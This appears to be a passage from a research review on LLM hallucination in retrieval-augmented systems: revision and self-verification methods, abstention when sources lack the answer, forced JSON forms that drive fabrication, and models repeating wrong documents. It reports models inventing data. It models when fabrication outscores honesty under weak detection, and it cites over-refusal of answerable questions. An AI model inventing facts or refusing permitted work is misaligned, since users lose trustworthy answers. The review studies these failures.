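Human raters judged what share of sentences the attached passages fully supported. For answers to factual questions, revision raised that share from 35.4% to 43.4% and kept the draft's intended meaning 90% of the time. An older editing system reached 48.3% but kept the meaning only 16% of the time, often because it cut the answer down to one sentence.

More than half the sentences still lacked full support after RARR revised them, partly because RARR tended to keep claims for which it found no evidence. That would be a poor rule for the analyst's summary, because an invented remark about margins may have nothing on the web to contradict it. Irrelevant evidence also led to errors. After finding a page advertising reruns of a 1980s police drama on the channel MeTV, RARR changed the show's original network from NBC, which was correct, to MeTV.

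### Asking the model to check itself

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model can check its own answer without a search. The model writes a draft, writes questions about the draft's claims, answers them and then revises the draft. In the paper's example, a chatbot lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but answers "Chicago" when asked where she was born.

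The model has to answer these questions without seeing the draft, because a model that can see its own mistake tends to repeat it. Only about 17% of the names Llama 65B gave in lists of this kind were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. The best version of the method cut wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, though right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

In biographies, the share of supported facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. The number of correct facts therefore stayed at roughly nine, while the number of false ones fell by about half. Like the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used, the method mostly removed errors, as expected when the checker has no new information.

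### Repairing answers written from sources

The most careful recent test appears in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026). The test used RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents, in which people have marked the unsupported passages. A trained detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers as faulty. Software split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims, and the model Qwen-2.5-32B estimated the probability that the source supported each one. The estimate was below 0.5 for 3,014 claims.

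The researchers compared three ways of repairing those claims with leaving the answers unchanged. The first deleted the claims. The second replaced each claim with the closest text from the source, and deleted it if the replacement failed a further check. The third had a smaller model rewrite the claim, with replacement and then deletion as fallbacks. One claim was that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, but the source supported only the 15 years. Deletion removed both details, while replacement and rewriting kept the supported one.

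Three language models then judged whether each answer still contained anything unsupported.

| | Untouched | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Answers faulty, judged by Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Answers faulty, judged by Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Answers faulty, judged by Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

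All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but their estimates of the benefit varied widely. The measured improvement was largest with Qwen as the judge, and Qwen had also been used to select the claims for repair. Gemma classified almost everything as faulty, including 97.7% of the flagged answers that people had marked as clean. Deletion scored best partly because a shorter answer contains less that could be wrong. Nobody measured whether the repaired answers were still useful.

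False alarms were common. Among the claims that could be matched to the human markings, Qwen caught 85.8% of the unsupported ones, but only 40.1% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. The whole system edited about 8% of clean answers and 77% of faulty ones. Mulakkayala and colleagues emphasize a much higher rate for clean answers, 83.5%, but it covers only the 176 that the detector wrongly flagged and excludes the 1,581 it left alone. However, an edit didn't always fix the right claim, and the detector was the best of five training runs.

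Checking names, dates and numbers one at a time can make errors easier to locate. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares each one with the best-matching retrieved passage. Part of the score for numbers is the count of distinct numbers found in both texts divided by the count found in either. If a summary gives revenue of 412 million, up 8%, and the filing gives 412 million, up 6%, this ratio is 1/3. The method also repeats the comparison without the best passage and with the punctuation removed, because a match that disappears was probably a coincidence.

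*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) tested a far more cautious system on 100 news summaries, 57 of which contained a small planted error such as a changed name or date. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat compared each claim with the start of the article, Wikipedia and web results. A third model, Qwen-Plus, rewrote a claim only if the first two models' average contradiction rating was above 0.5.

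This system left all 43 accurate summaries unchanged, but also most of the inaccurate ones. The average factuality score of the inaccurate summaries rose only from 67 to 69 out of 100. When Xie and Ni replaced Qwen-Plus with a Llama model, the system made no edits. Their three human raters, however, scored the corrected summaries 4.08 out of 5 for reliability, compared with 3.72 for the originals. That gain is hard to reconcile with how few summaries the system changed.

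### Searching before or after the draft

The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that, among the approaches it reviewed that use outside documents, 58% retrieve them before the model writes and 18% afterwards.

When the search comes first, the source can shape the whole answer. If a filing opens with a fall in margins, the summary will probably mention it. If a draft leaves margins out, a checker that bases its questions on the draft won't check for them. A fixed checklist of what every summary must cover would help. The revised text also keeps the draft's reasoning. RARR corrected a claim that Homer Simpson has five fingers to say he has four, but it kept the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand.

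Searching after the draft is written lets a checker see exactly which claims need evidence. The analyst's request names only a company and a quarter, but the draft may cite a currency movement or a factory closure as a cause, and the checker can look up each of these. The wording of the query can affect which evidence the checker finds. One draft said that California produces the most peaches. When Gao, Dai and colleagues searched for that sentence, they found an article that agreed with it. When they searched for the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?", they found a newer article that named South Carolina.

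*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) compared revising a draft with writing a fresh answer from retrieved passages, on 25,870 questions. Llama 3.1 8B did 1.9 to 4.5 percentage points better when revising, depending on the search method. OLMo 3 7B did 0.9 to 2.2 points better when writing a fresh answer. Both models are small, and the experiment tested the effect of seeing a draft, not of searching for the draft's particular claims.

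Llama's revisions corrected 9% to 13% of all drafts and changed about 3% from right to wrong. In one case the draft correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife. The top passage confirmed this, but it also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and the model changed its answer to her.

The best results came from keeping both the draft and the fresh answer and training a model to choose between them. For Llama, this was about two points better than choosing between the draft and its revision, and adding the revision as a third choice brought no significant improvement. Where the draft was wrong, fresh answers were right more often than revisions, so reading a draft first may make it harder for a model to avoid the draft's mistakes.

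Some of the benefit credited to checking may come from answering the question a second time. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) describes cases in which a stronger reviewing model discarded a weak draft and answered from scratch. This corrected some wrong answers but also replaced some right ones. If the reviewer ignores the draft, it would be simpler to give the stronger model the question and the source at the start.

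The order of steps also affects citations. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared systems that cite sources while writing with systems that add citations to a finished draft. Human raters found every claim properly supported in 78% of the answers with later citations and 69% of the others. On a set of claims for fact-checking, the systems that cited while writing were more accurate (94% against 75%) but found far fewer of the relevant sources (27% against 74%). The two groups of systems also differed in other ways. Retrieval mattered more than order, raising the accuracy of citations added while writing from 27% to 77% on the fact-checking claims.

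### Calls, delay and cost

A system that searches first can work with one search and one model call. If a draft raises six questions, RARR needs six searches and up to 16 model calls: one for the draft, three to write the questions, six for comparisons and up to six for edits. The comparisons have to run in sequence because each edit changes the text. Xie and Ni's system took about a minute per summary. A product could show the reader the draft in the meantime, but then it could not stop a bad answer from reaching them.

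Checking can also cost much more than writing. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), which had models write misinformation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost 1.4 cents per article and the fact-checking agent cost 17.9 cents. Web searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost. The analyst's firm would avoid most of that expense, since it already has the filing. For figures copied from a database, ordinary software can compare them with the source, much as Hoang did with the flight tables.

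Developers can save money by checking some claims less thoroughly. The checker in *EAVer* (2026) skips the search when it is highly confident about every claim concerning a person or thing, but this lets confident mistakes through. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compared Jev, a cheap model that only classifies claims, with Astra, a frontier language model that cost 187 times as much. On 495 claims, their accuracy was almost identical, at 73.3% and 73.8% (averaged over true and false claims). Sending Astra only the claims on which Jev was least sure cut the cost from $8.93 to $2.92 per thousand claims, but this combination approved 5 percentage points more of the false ones. The first author's company sells claim verification, so it has an interest in cheap checking.

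### When one model writes and checks

A firm may want to use the same model to write answers and check them, but a model that gets a fact wrong when writing may well get it wrong again when checking. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers without being told which model had written them. They were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was.

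*PROVE* (2026), also on medical images, measured how often a checker rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one. Guessing would score 0.5. Models checking their own answers scored 0.726 on average, and GPT-5.4 checking other models' answers scored 0.821. Part of the gap could be because GPT-5.4 is a stronger checker, but it also scored lower on its own answers (0.801) than on those of other models. Using a different version from the same developer as the checker may not be enough, since *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that the strongest reasoning models gained least from checking themselves, somewhat more from checkers in the same family and most from checkers in other families.

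Self-checking can still help when the second pass has something new to use. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a checker can focus on one claim, look up evidence the writer missed, and compare several drafts that disagree. A model that wrongly wrote 1.3 billion from memory may repeat the figure if asked to recall it again, but has a good chance of noticing the error if it must find the line in the filing.

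### How detection changes the incentive

In the earlier example of a quarterly report, inventing the data has an expected score of 1 − 2d, where d is the chance of detection, and admitting that the data never arrived scores 0.2. Admitting it is therefore the better choice when d is above 0.4. If a checker raises d from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected score for inventing the data falls from 0.4 to −0.4, and the better choice changes from inventing to admitting.

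The table adds the honest full report and assumes that writing it costs 0.2 in effort.

| Chance of detection | Data supplied | Invent | Admit failure | Honest full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 0.4 | 0.2 | Not possible |
| 0.7 | No | −0.4 | 0.2 | Not possible |
| 0.3 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | Yes | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Checking makes disclosing that the data is missing score higher than inventing it, but the analyst still has no report. Supplying the data makes a complete and truthful report score higher than an invented one, even with weak checking, as long as the work is easy. If the data comes as a folder of two hundred filings and the effort lowers the score by 0.7, the honest report scores only 0.3. Inventing then still scores higher at a detection rate of 0.3, while the honest report scores higher at 0.7, so the analyst needs both the data and stronger checking.

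False alarms weaken the effect. If the checker wrongly rejects a share f of honest reports, and a rejection scores −1, an honest report scores 1 − 2f on average, minus the effort. With an effort of 0.2, it scores no better than admitting failure once f reaches 0.3. Above that, a model would score best by claiming that it had no data even when it did. Mulakkayala and colleagues' whole system had a detection rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 8%. At those rates, an honest report would score 0.64 and an invented one −0.54. The rates count any edit as a detection, though, so they are only a rough guide.

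Checking answers changes the model's behavior only if the results feed into its training or into the choice of which model to release. A checker that only corrects drafts leaves the weights unchanged, so the model will keep making things up just as often. Chen and colleagues used the checker's verdict as the training reward. Their checker had documents to compare with the answer, so it could also avoid the limit that Mason and Anand proved for supervisors who see only the text.

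Training can also teach a model to check a draft answer before giving it. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) used worked examples in which a model drafts an answer, writes and answers a probing question, compares the two results, and either answers or declines. This cut hallucination rates by 9.7% to 53.3%, with a modest loss of correct answers.

Developers who don't train on the check results can still use them to choose between models, provided they count the errors in the drafts. If they compare only the corrected answers, an error-prone model with a good checker may look as reliable as a more accurate one.

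## When the supplied material does not contain the answer

When the supplied documents lack the answer, a model may report the gap, guess as it would have without the documents, or guess more confidently because it has documents on the subject. Experiments have found all three outcomes. Which one occurs seems to depend largely on how close the documents come to answering the question and on whether the requested format leaves room to report a gap.

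### Relevant but not sufficient

A passage can be about exactly the right subject and still not answer the question. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give an example about the "Page Not Found" error, known as a 404. The question asks which famous laboratory had a room 404 that stored the central database of error messages. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient context. A passage explaining that 404 errors come from mistyped addresses and moved pages is highly relevant but insufficient, because it mentions no laboratory. (The CERN story is probably a myth, but context can be sufficient without being true.)

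*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. Reaching that answer may require combining several facts, but all the connections have to be in the text. For example, a passage that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace, but it becomes sufficient if it adds that all her children were born there too.

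Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label questions by this definition. They gave it the question, the context and one worked example, but not the correct answer. On 115 difficult cases that people had already labeled, it was right 93% of the time. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text gave the right label 81% of the time, but a live system can't use this method because it doesn't have the correct answer. Of the multi-step questions in MuSiQue, 55.4% had insufficient context.

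### What the 2024 models did

With retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident.

Some of that fall is welcome, because retrieval made some of the questions answerable. Gemini's 100% may also be partly an artifact of the prompt, which told models to answer solely from the search results. If the runs without retrieval used the same prompt, Gemini was only following instructions when it abstained every time. The result for Gemma 27B, a smaller open model, is more worrying. Rashtchian and Juan report that it gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. However, the questions that retrieval fails on may be harder than the rest, which could explain some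 of the increase.

Models' answers were marked correct on 35% to 62% of questions whose context was labeled insufficient. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, or the context supplied part of the needed information and the model had learned the rest. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess could be right. In other cases, the label or the grade was wrong.

Refusing every question with insufficient context would therefore lose many correct answers. If a model gets 35% of these questions right and the rest wrong, refusing them all scores better than answering them all only when the error penalty is above 0.54. If it gets 62% right, the penalty must be above 1.63. The true thresholds are higher because the models abstained on some of the questions they didn't get right, and abstaining carries no penalty.

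### Selective answering

Joren and colleagues propose a compromise that combines the sufficiency label with the model's confidence. A second, smaller rating model supplies the label. For open models, they measured confidence by sampling 20 answers to a question and repeatedly asking the model whether each was correct. Because proprietary models cost more to query, they asked those models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each.

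A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then uses the two signals to estimate the risk that the answer is wrong. The system abstains when the risk is above a chosen cutoff. If the estimates are accurate, a firm that sets the error penalty at 3 should set the cutoff at 25%. The language model doesn't change, so the firm can use a different cutoff for each task.

Using the sufficiency label along with confidence, rather than confidence alone, raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10 percentage points in many settings. It didn't help, for example, with Gemma on MuSiQue, where the model got only 18.4% of questions right and the regression gave the label no weight.

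Fine-tuning was less successful. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved context, and in two of the three versions they changed 400 of the reference answers to "I don't know". Each cell shows the percentages of MuSiQue questions that the model then answered correctly, abstained on and answered incorrectly.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
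| None | 19.6 / 53.6 / 26.8 | 28.8 / 11.8 / 59.4 |
| Correct answers only | 29.2 / 31.4 / 39.4 | 31.4 / 0 / 68.6 |
| "I don't know" for 400 random questions | 26.8 / 37.2 / 36.0 | 23.0 / 1.2 / 75.8 |
| "I don't know" for 400 with insufficient context | 25.0 / 38.8 / 36.2 | 23.0 / 2.2 / 74.8 |

With all three versions, both models abstained less and made more errors than without training. A likely reason is that 400 changed answers were too few. If about 55% of the training questions had insufficient context, as in the test sample, there were about 1,100 such questions, and about 700 of them still taught the model to give a specific answer that its context didn't support. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on unknown facts does similar damage. TruthRL's three-valued reward taught abstention much better, so the failure was probably due to this training data rather than to training in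 general.

### Newer models and near misses

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), a recent benchmark, suggests the opposite. It tests models on questions about the video game Minecraft and lets them search the game's wiki as it stood on March 31, 2025. Of the questions, 700 were answerable and another 300 were about things the wiki documented only later, such as how many armor points copper horse armor provides. Searching for that returns pages about leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, which are relevant but don't contain the answer.

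Across 27 models, some tested with and without extended reasoning, the average rate of correct abstention was 17.1% without retrieval and 56.4% with one search. When the models could request up to two more rounds of searching, the average fell to 46.4%. The table shows some of the models, with extended reasoning turned off where possible.

| Model | No retrieval | One search | Repeated searches |
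|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 83.3% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.0% | 60.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3% | 36.0% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 6.0% |

This doesn't really contradict the 2024 results. Joren and colleagues counted abstentions on all questions, including ones that retrieval had made answerable, whereas Thakur and colleagues counted them only on questions where abstaining was right. So retrieval can reduce total abstentions and still make a model more likely to abstain when it should.

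Thakur and colleagues also give no credit for *premise denial*, where a model asserts that the thing in the question doesn't exist. Qwen3 32B, for example, replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item" and that it therefore provides 0 points. A model with old information can't know that an item doesn't exist. Premise denials made up 32.4% of replies without retrieval and 13.8% with one search. The gain from retrieval remained when the researchers counted denials as abstentions.

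Larger and newer models weren't reliably better at abstaining, although larger ones answered more accurately. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) also found that neither size nor extended reasoning helped models refuse when the context was flawed. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

Passages that nearly contain the answer seem to do the most harm. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) give the example of a question asking which disease lovastatin treats. The answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but the passage names only the broader family, "hyperlipidemia". They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that included the option "Not enough information to tell". A page about the drug that mentioned neither the disease nor its family raised abstention by 28.5 points compared with no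 page. A page that named only the family raised it by about half as much, so the models answered more often, and roughly half of those extra answers were wrong.

To check that the family name was the cause, Rayeed and colleagues took pages that named the disease and either replaced its name with the family name or deleted the sentences that mentioned it. Abstention was 17.4 points lower with the replacement than with the deletion. A passage that partly answers the question is therefore worse for honesty than one that clearly doesn't answer it. An annual revenue figure might have the same effect when an analyst asks about one quarter, though nobody here tested financial data.

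The more a model searches, the more passages it can find that are related to the question but don't answer it. In one *DeclineCraft* case, GPT-OSS 120B searched once and correctly declined to answer a question about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube. When it searched more, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested models on questions that no search could settle, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Giving nine models a search tool raised their average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but eight of the nine abstained less often on the unanswerable ones. Most of the drops were small. The abstention rate of Hermes3-3B, a very small model, fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the rates of the other eight fell by an average of 2.5 points.

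### When the form has no room for "I don't know"

Developers often have a model fill in a form, because other programs can read a form more easily than a paragraph. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested whether the form affects the model's honesty. The model receives a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. It must then describe how people are reacting, which nobody could do from those numbers.

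The post and the question stay the same across three answer formats. In the first, the model writes a few sentences. The second is a JSON form where every field can be left empty or filled with "insufficient evidence". The third is a form that requires a sentiment from a fixed list, several themes and a representative quote, with no option for missing evidence.

The table shows how often each model invented a reaction. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except for Opus, which had 53 trials for each of the two forms.

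| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
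| Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 2B (each) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case. It was almost always honest in prose and in the form that let it decline to give a reaction, but it invented a reaction every time the form required one. It had the same information about the post each time, so the format must have caused the difference.

Usman presents this as a general effect, but the other models' results support this less well. Most of the open models fabricate in any format. They already invented a reaction in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the form could hardly make them worse. Haiku and Opus mostly refused to fill in the strict form and wrote an explanation instead. Those explanations are honest, but a program expecting JSON would treat them as a crash.

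The option to report insufficient evidence worked for GPT-5.5 and Opus but hardly at all for most of the open models. Usman also ran five of those models with software that let them write only a valid form. In about 200 trials with the option available, they never used it for the sentiment, the themes or the quote, but used it 12 times for a less important field about how controversial the post was.

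Instructions didn't reliably help either. In an earlier version of the task, telling the models not to infer sentiment cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With the strict form, the same instruction had no effect on four of six models, including GPT-5.5. It worked completely on Phi-4, which left every field empty, and Opus mostly refused with or without it. Each model had only ten trials.

A second test used customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. With the strict form, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, usually from clues such as a high priority. It never invented a quote, because it could write "no quote available" in that text field, whereas it had to choose the mood from a fixed list. The three Claude models invented nothing in any format, even though Sonnet had invented a crowd's opinion in 90% of trials. A model's honesty on one kind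 of form therefore doesn't reliably predict its honesty on another. When the transcript was supplied, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

Usman thinks developers train models to follow a format strictly but to treat abstaining as only a mild preference. This fits the incentive account, and the differences within the Claude family suggest that training matters more than size, but the experiment didn't vary the training. Models also can't comply with the strict form honestly, so whoever designed it is partly to blame. The required list of flights in Hoang's test may have had the same effect.

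### Longer documents

In a much larger test, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured how often 35 open-weight models invent answers about documents supplied to them. Roig first created a database of made-up facts, then used templates to turn it into documents. The models therefore can't know the facts from training, and anyone can tell exactly which facts are missing. Some questions asked about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, and others about details that a particular document leaves out, so any specific answer to these questions is invented.

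With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model, GLM 4.5, invented answers to 1.19% of these trap questions. The median model did so about 25% of the time. These rates are for each model's best temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, so rates in ordinary use would probably be somewhat higher.

| Model | Facts found, 32,000 tokens | Invented, 32,000 | Invented, 128,000 | Invented, 200,000 |
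|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% | 12.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

A model that is good at finding facts in a document may still invent facts that aren't there. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B found about the same share of the facts that were present, but Llama invented answers almost 15 times as often. They would score about the same on a test with only answerable questions. Invention rates followed a model's family more than its size, and Llama 3.1 70B invented answers more often than the 8B version. All the models read the same kind of documents, so the differences probably come from training. This is what we would expect if supplied data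 improves answers to the questions it covers, and scoring during training determines how a model responds to other questions.

Models tended to do worse with longer inputs. All 11 models that could take 200,000 tokens invented answers more often at that length than at 32,000, and their median rate rose from 23% to 41%. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens the pattern was less consistent, with 19 of 26 models getting worse and 7 getting better. Roig emphasizes that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but that figure can overstate the effect of length, because the 11 models tested there didn't include the five best from the shortest test.

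Adding more documents raises the chance that the context contains the answer, but it also makes the model more likely to make one up when the answer is still missing. The study didn't test proprietary models, and newer ones may handle long inputs better.

### Judging what a model knows from its training data

When the context is insufficient, a model may still have learned the answer in training. Researchers usually estimate what a model has learned by asking it questions and treating those it keeps getting wrong as unknown. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, instead searched the training data of Pythia, an old open model whose developers published its training text. One earlier criterion treats a question as unanswerable if the model doesn't get it right every time. The training data contained the answers to 94.7% of the questions this criterion labels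 unanswerable.

They then built a system called RETAIN, which finds the ten passages of training data most similar to the question. A version of Pythia trained for the purpose classifies each passage as sufficient or insufficient to answer it. If none is sufficient, the system replies "I don't know". Otherwise, another trained version answers from the first sufficient passage. RETAIN is thus retrieval-augmented generation over the model's own training data, with a sufficiency check.

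On trivia questions, RETAIN scored 58.6 on a 100-point scale that combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of answerable questions it gets right. Pythia alone scored 30.8, and the best rival method, R-Tuning, scored 40.1. Only about 5% of the test questions were unanswerable, so RETAIN's higher score mostly reflects better answers and is weaker evidence about abstention. RETAIN declined to answer 87.6% of a separate set of 930 questions that nobody can answer.

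Tests with parts of the system removed showed that training Pythia to answer from passages helped only when the system included the check. Without the check, retrieval scored 40.0 with an untrained Pythia and 19.7 with a trained one. Kusuma and colleagues explain that every passage in that training contained the answer, so the model learned to respond as if this were always the case. With the check, the same training raised the score from 46.6 to 58.6.

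The main obstacle to using RETAIN is that most developers don't publish their training data. A model can't always recall a fact it was trained on, so the system gives it the passage again. The analyst's question is about a quarter that closed after training, so the search would find nothing about it and RETAIN should decline to answer.

### Checks, blank fields and further searches

Rashtchian and Juan recommend checking whether the context is sufficient before the model writes. The short-question example gives a rough idea of the benefit. A model that couldn't detect whether the source had the answer got 78% of those questions right and 22% wrong. If a separate check were 93% accurate, and the system abstained when the check found the source insufficient, it would get 71% right and 5% wrong. This scores better if the error penalty is above about 0.4. That threshold assumes the model gets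 10% of the questions right without a sufficient source. If it got half right, which is within the range that Joren and colleagues found, the penalty would have to be above about 1.5.

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) points out that the check must also use far less compute than writing the answer, because it runs on every request, and that earlier checks relied on large models. *SURE-RAG* (2026) instead checks a proposed answer against the passages and labels it supported, refuted or insufficient. A database lookup needs no separate check, because an empty result already shows that the record is missing.

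The model also needs an explicit way to say that the data is absent. In a form, every required field should have an "insufficient evidence" option, and the operator should test whether the chosen model uses it. For prose, a one-sentence instruction can be enough. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked three-part questions and supplied material that often covered only one or two of the parts. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Telling them to answer only from the material, and to say when it didn't cover a part, cut these rates to 0% and 6%.

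That pilot had only 30 cases, and an instruction seems to work less well when the material almost contains the answer. Rayeed and colleagues told models to choose "Not enough information to tell" when a page named only a broad category, but this didn't solve the problem. Models can also be too cautious. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly declined 25.9% of answerable questions, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

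Operators can test their systems with questions whose answers are definitely not in the collection, which *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) calls *knowledge-gap canaries*. Any attempt to answer one loses points, even if the answer is right, because it shows that the model is using its memory instead of the documents. This is stricter than the scoring in *Sufficient Context*, but it suits a firm whose readers will assume that every figure came from a filing.

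If the check fails, the system can search again before giving up. In *DeclineCraft*, extra searches raised accuracy only from 68.5% to 69.3% and cut correct abstention by ten points. But the first search had already found the right passage for 91% of answerable questions, so more searching could add little. A second search should help more where the first often fails, provided it looks for the specific missing fact and the system checks the new passages before using them.

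A search can also find evidence that there is no answer yet. Xie and colleagues found that models abstained considerably more often when the retrieved text included such evidence. An operator could supply it deliberately, for example by adding a record that the company hasn't yet published its results for the quarter. The model could then answer truthfully by reading the record, just as it would with a revenue figure.

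## When an answer matches its source but is not true or useful

Supplying data rewards a model for agreeing with its source. This agreement, called *faithfulness*, ensures a true answer only if the source is right and the model uses it properly. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. If the search returns a page that repeats this common misconception, a model that answers "yes" is faithful to the page but wrong.

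Wrong sources limit how far supplied data can raise p, the chance that an answer is right. If one source in ten is wrong and the model repeats the errors, p in the earlier example with short questions falls from 0.95 to about 0.86. The model should then answer only if the penalty for an error is below about 6, down from 19.

The scoring may also miss these errors. Lai and Huang (2026) point out in *FutureBench* that one task in FaithEval, a benchmark of faithfulness, gives credit for following a passage that contradicts known facts. In their own benchmark, the true answer stays correct whatever the passage claims. The same reply could therefore pass one test and fail the other. Which test is suitable depends on whether the user wants to know what a document claims or what is true.

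### Setting a document against a model's memory

To test whether a model will follow a wrong document, researchers usually ask it a question with no documents, alter the answer in a relevant document, and ask again with that document in the prompt. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) did this in *ClashEval* with 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They also changed names to varying degrees, for example from Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

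When only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o gave the document's wrong answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the document was right, both models used it about 90% of the time. Claude Opus therefore repeated far fewer of the documents' errors without rejecting more good documents, so a model can avoid many errors in its sources and still use the correct information they contain.

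The models were more likely to repeat small errors from a document than large ones. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg. It answered 30 mg when given the original document, which listed that dose, and 45 mg when given a copy altered to that figure, but it answered 20 mg when the altered figure was 300 mg. Readers are also less likely to notice the smaller error.

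### How often newer models follow a wrong document

Newer models still readily follow wrong documents, though how often they do so depends heavily on the prompt. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, such as one that misnamed the director of an obscure film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

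Those figures overstate how often the models abandoned a correct answer, because Claude could answer only 52% of the questions unaided and GPT-5.5 only 62%. A second version of the test, which reminded each model of its own earlier answer, gave nearly the same result. On questions they had originally answered correctly, GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time and Claude 93.2%.

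On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata warned the models that the document might contain errors and told them to use their own knowledge. With these instructions, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence only 6.1% of the time and Claude only 7.6%. The rates were higher for the open-weight models, at 50.6% for Llama 4 Maverick and 70.8% for DeepSeek V3. So by default, the models seem to treat a statement in the prompt as something the user wants them to accept.

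Differences in set-up also help explain why older studies disagree. Jeripity Venkata compares a 2021 study, in which models answered from memory about 47% of the time, with a later one in which they followed the document about 96% of the time. The 2021 study swapped a name in an otherwise unchanged passage, which left clues that something was wrong. The later study used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

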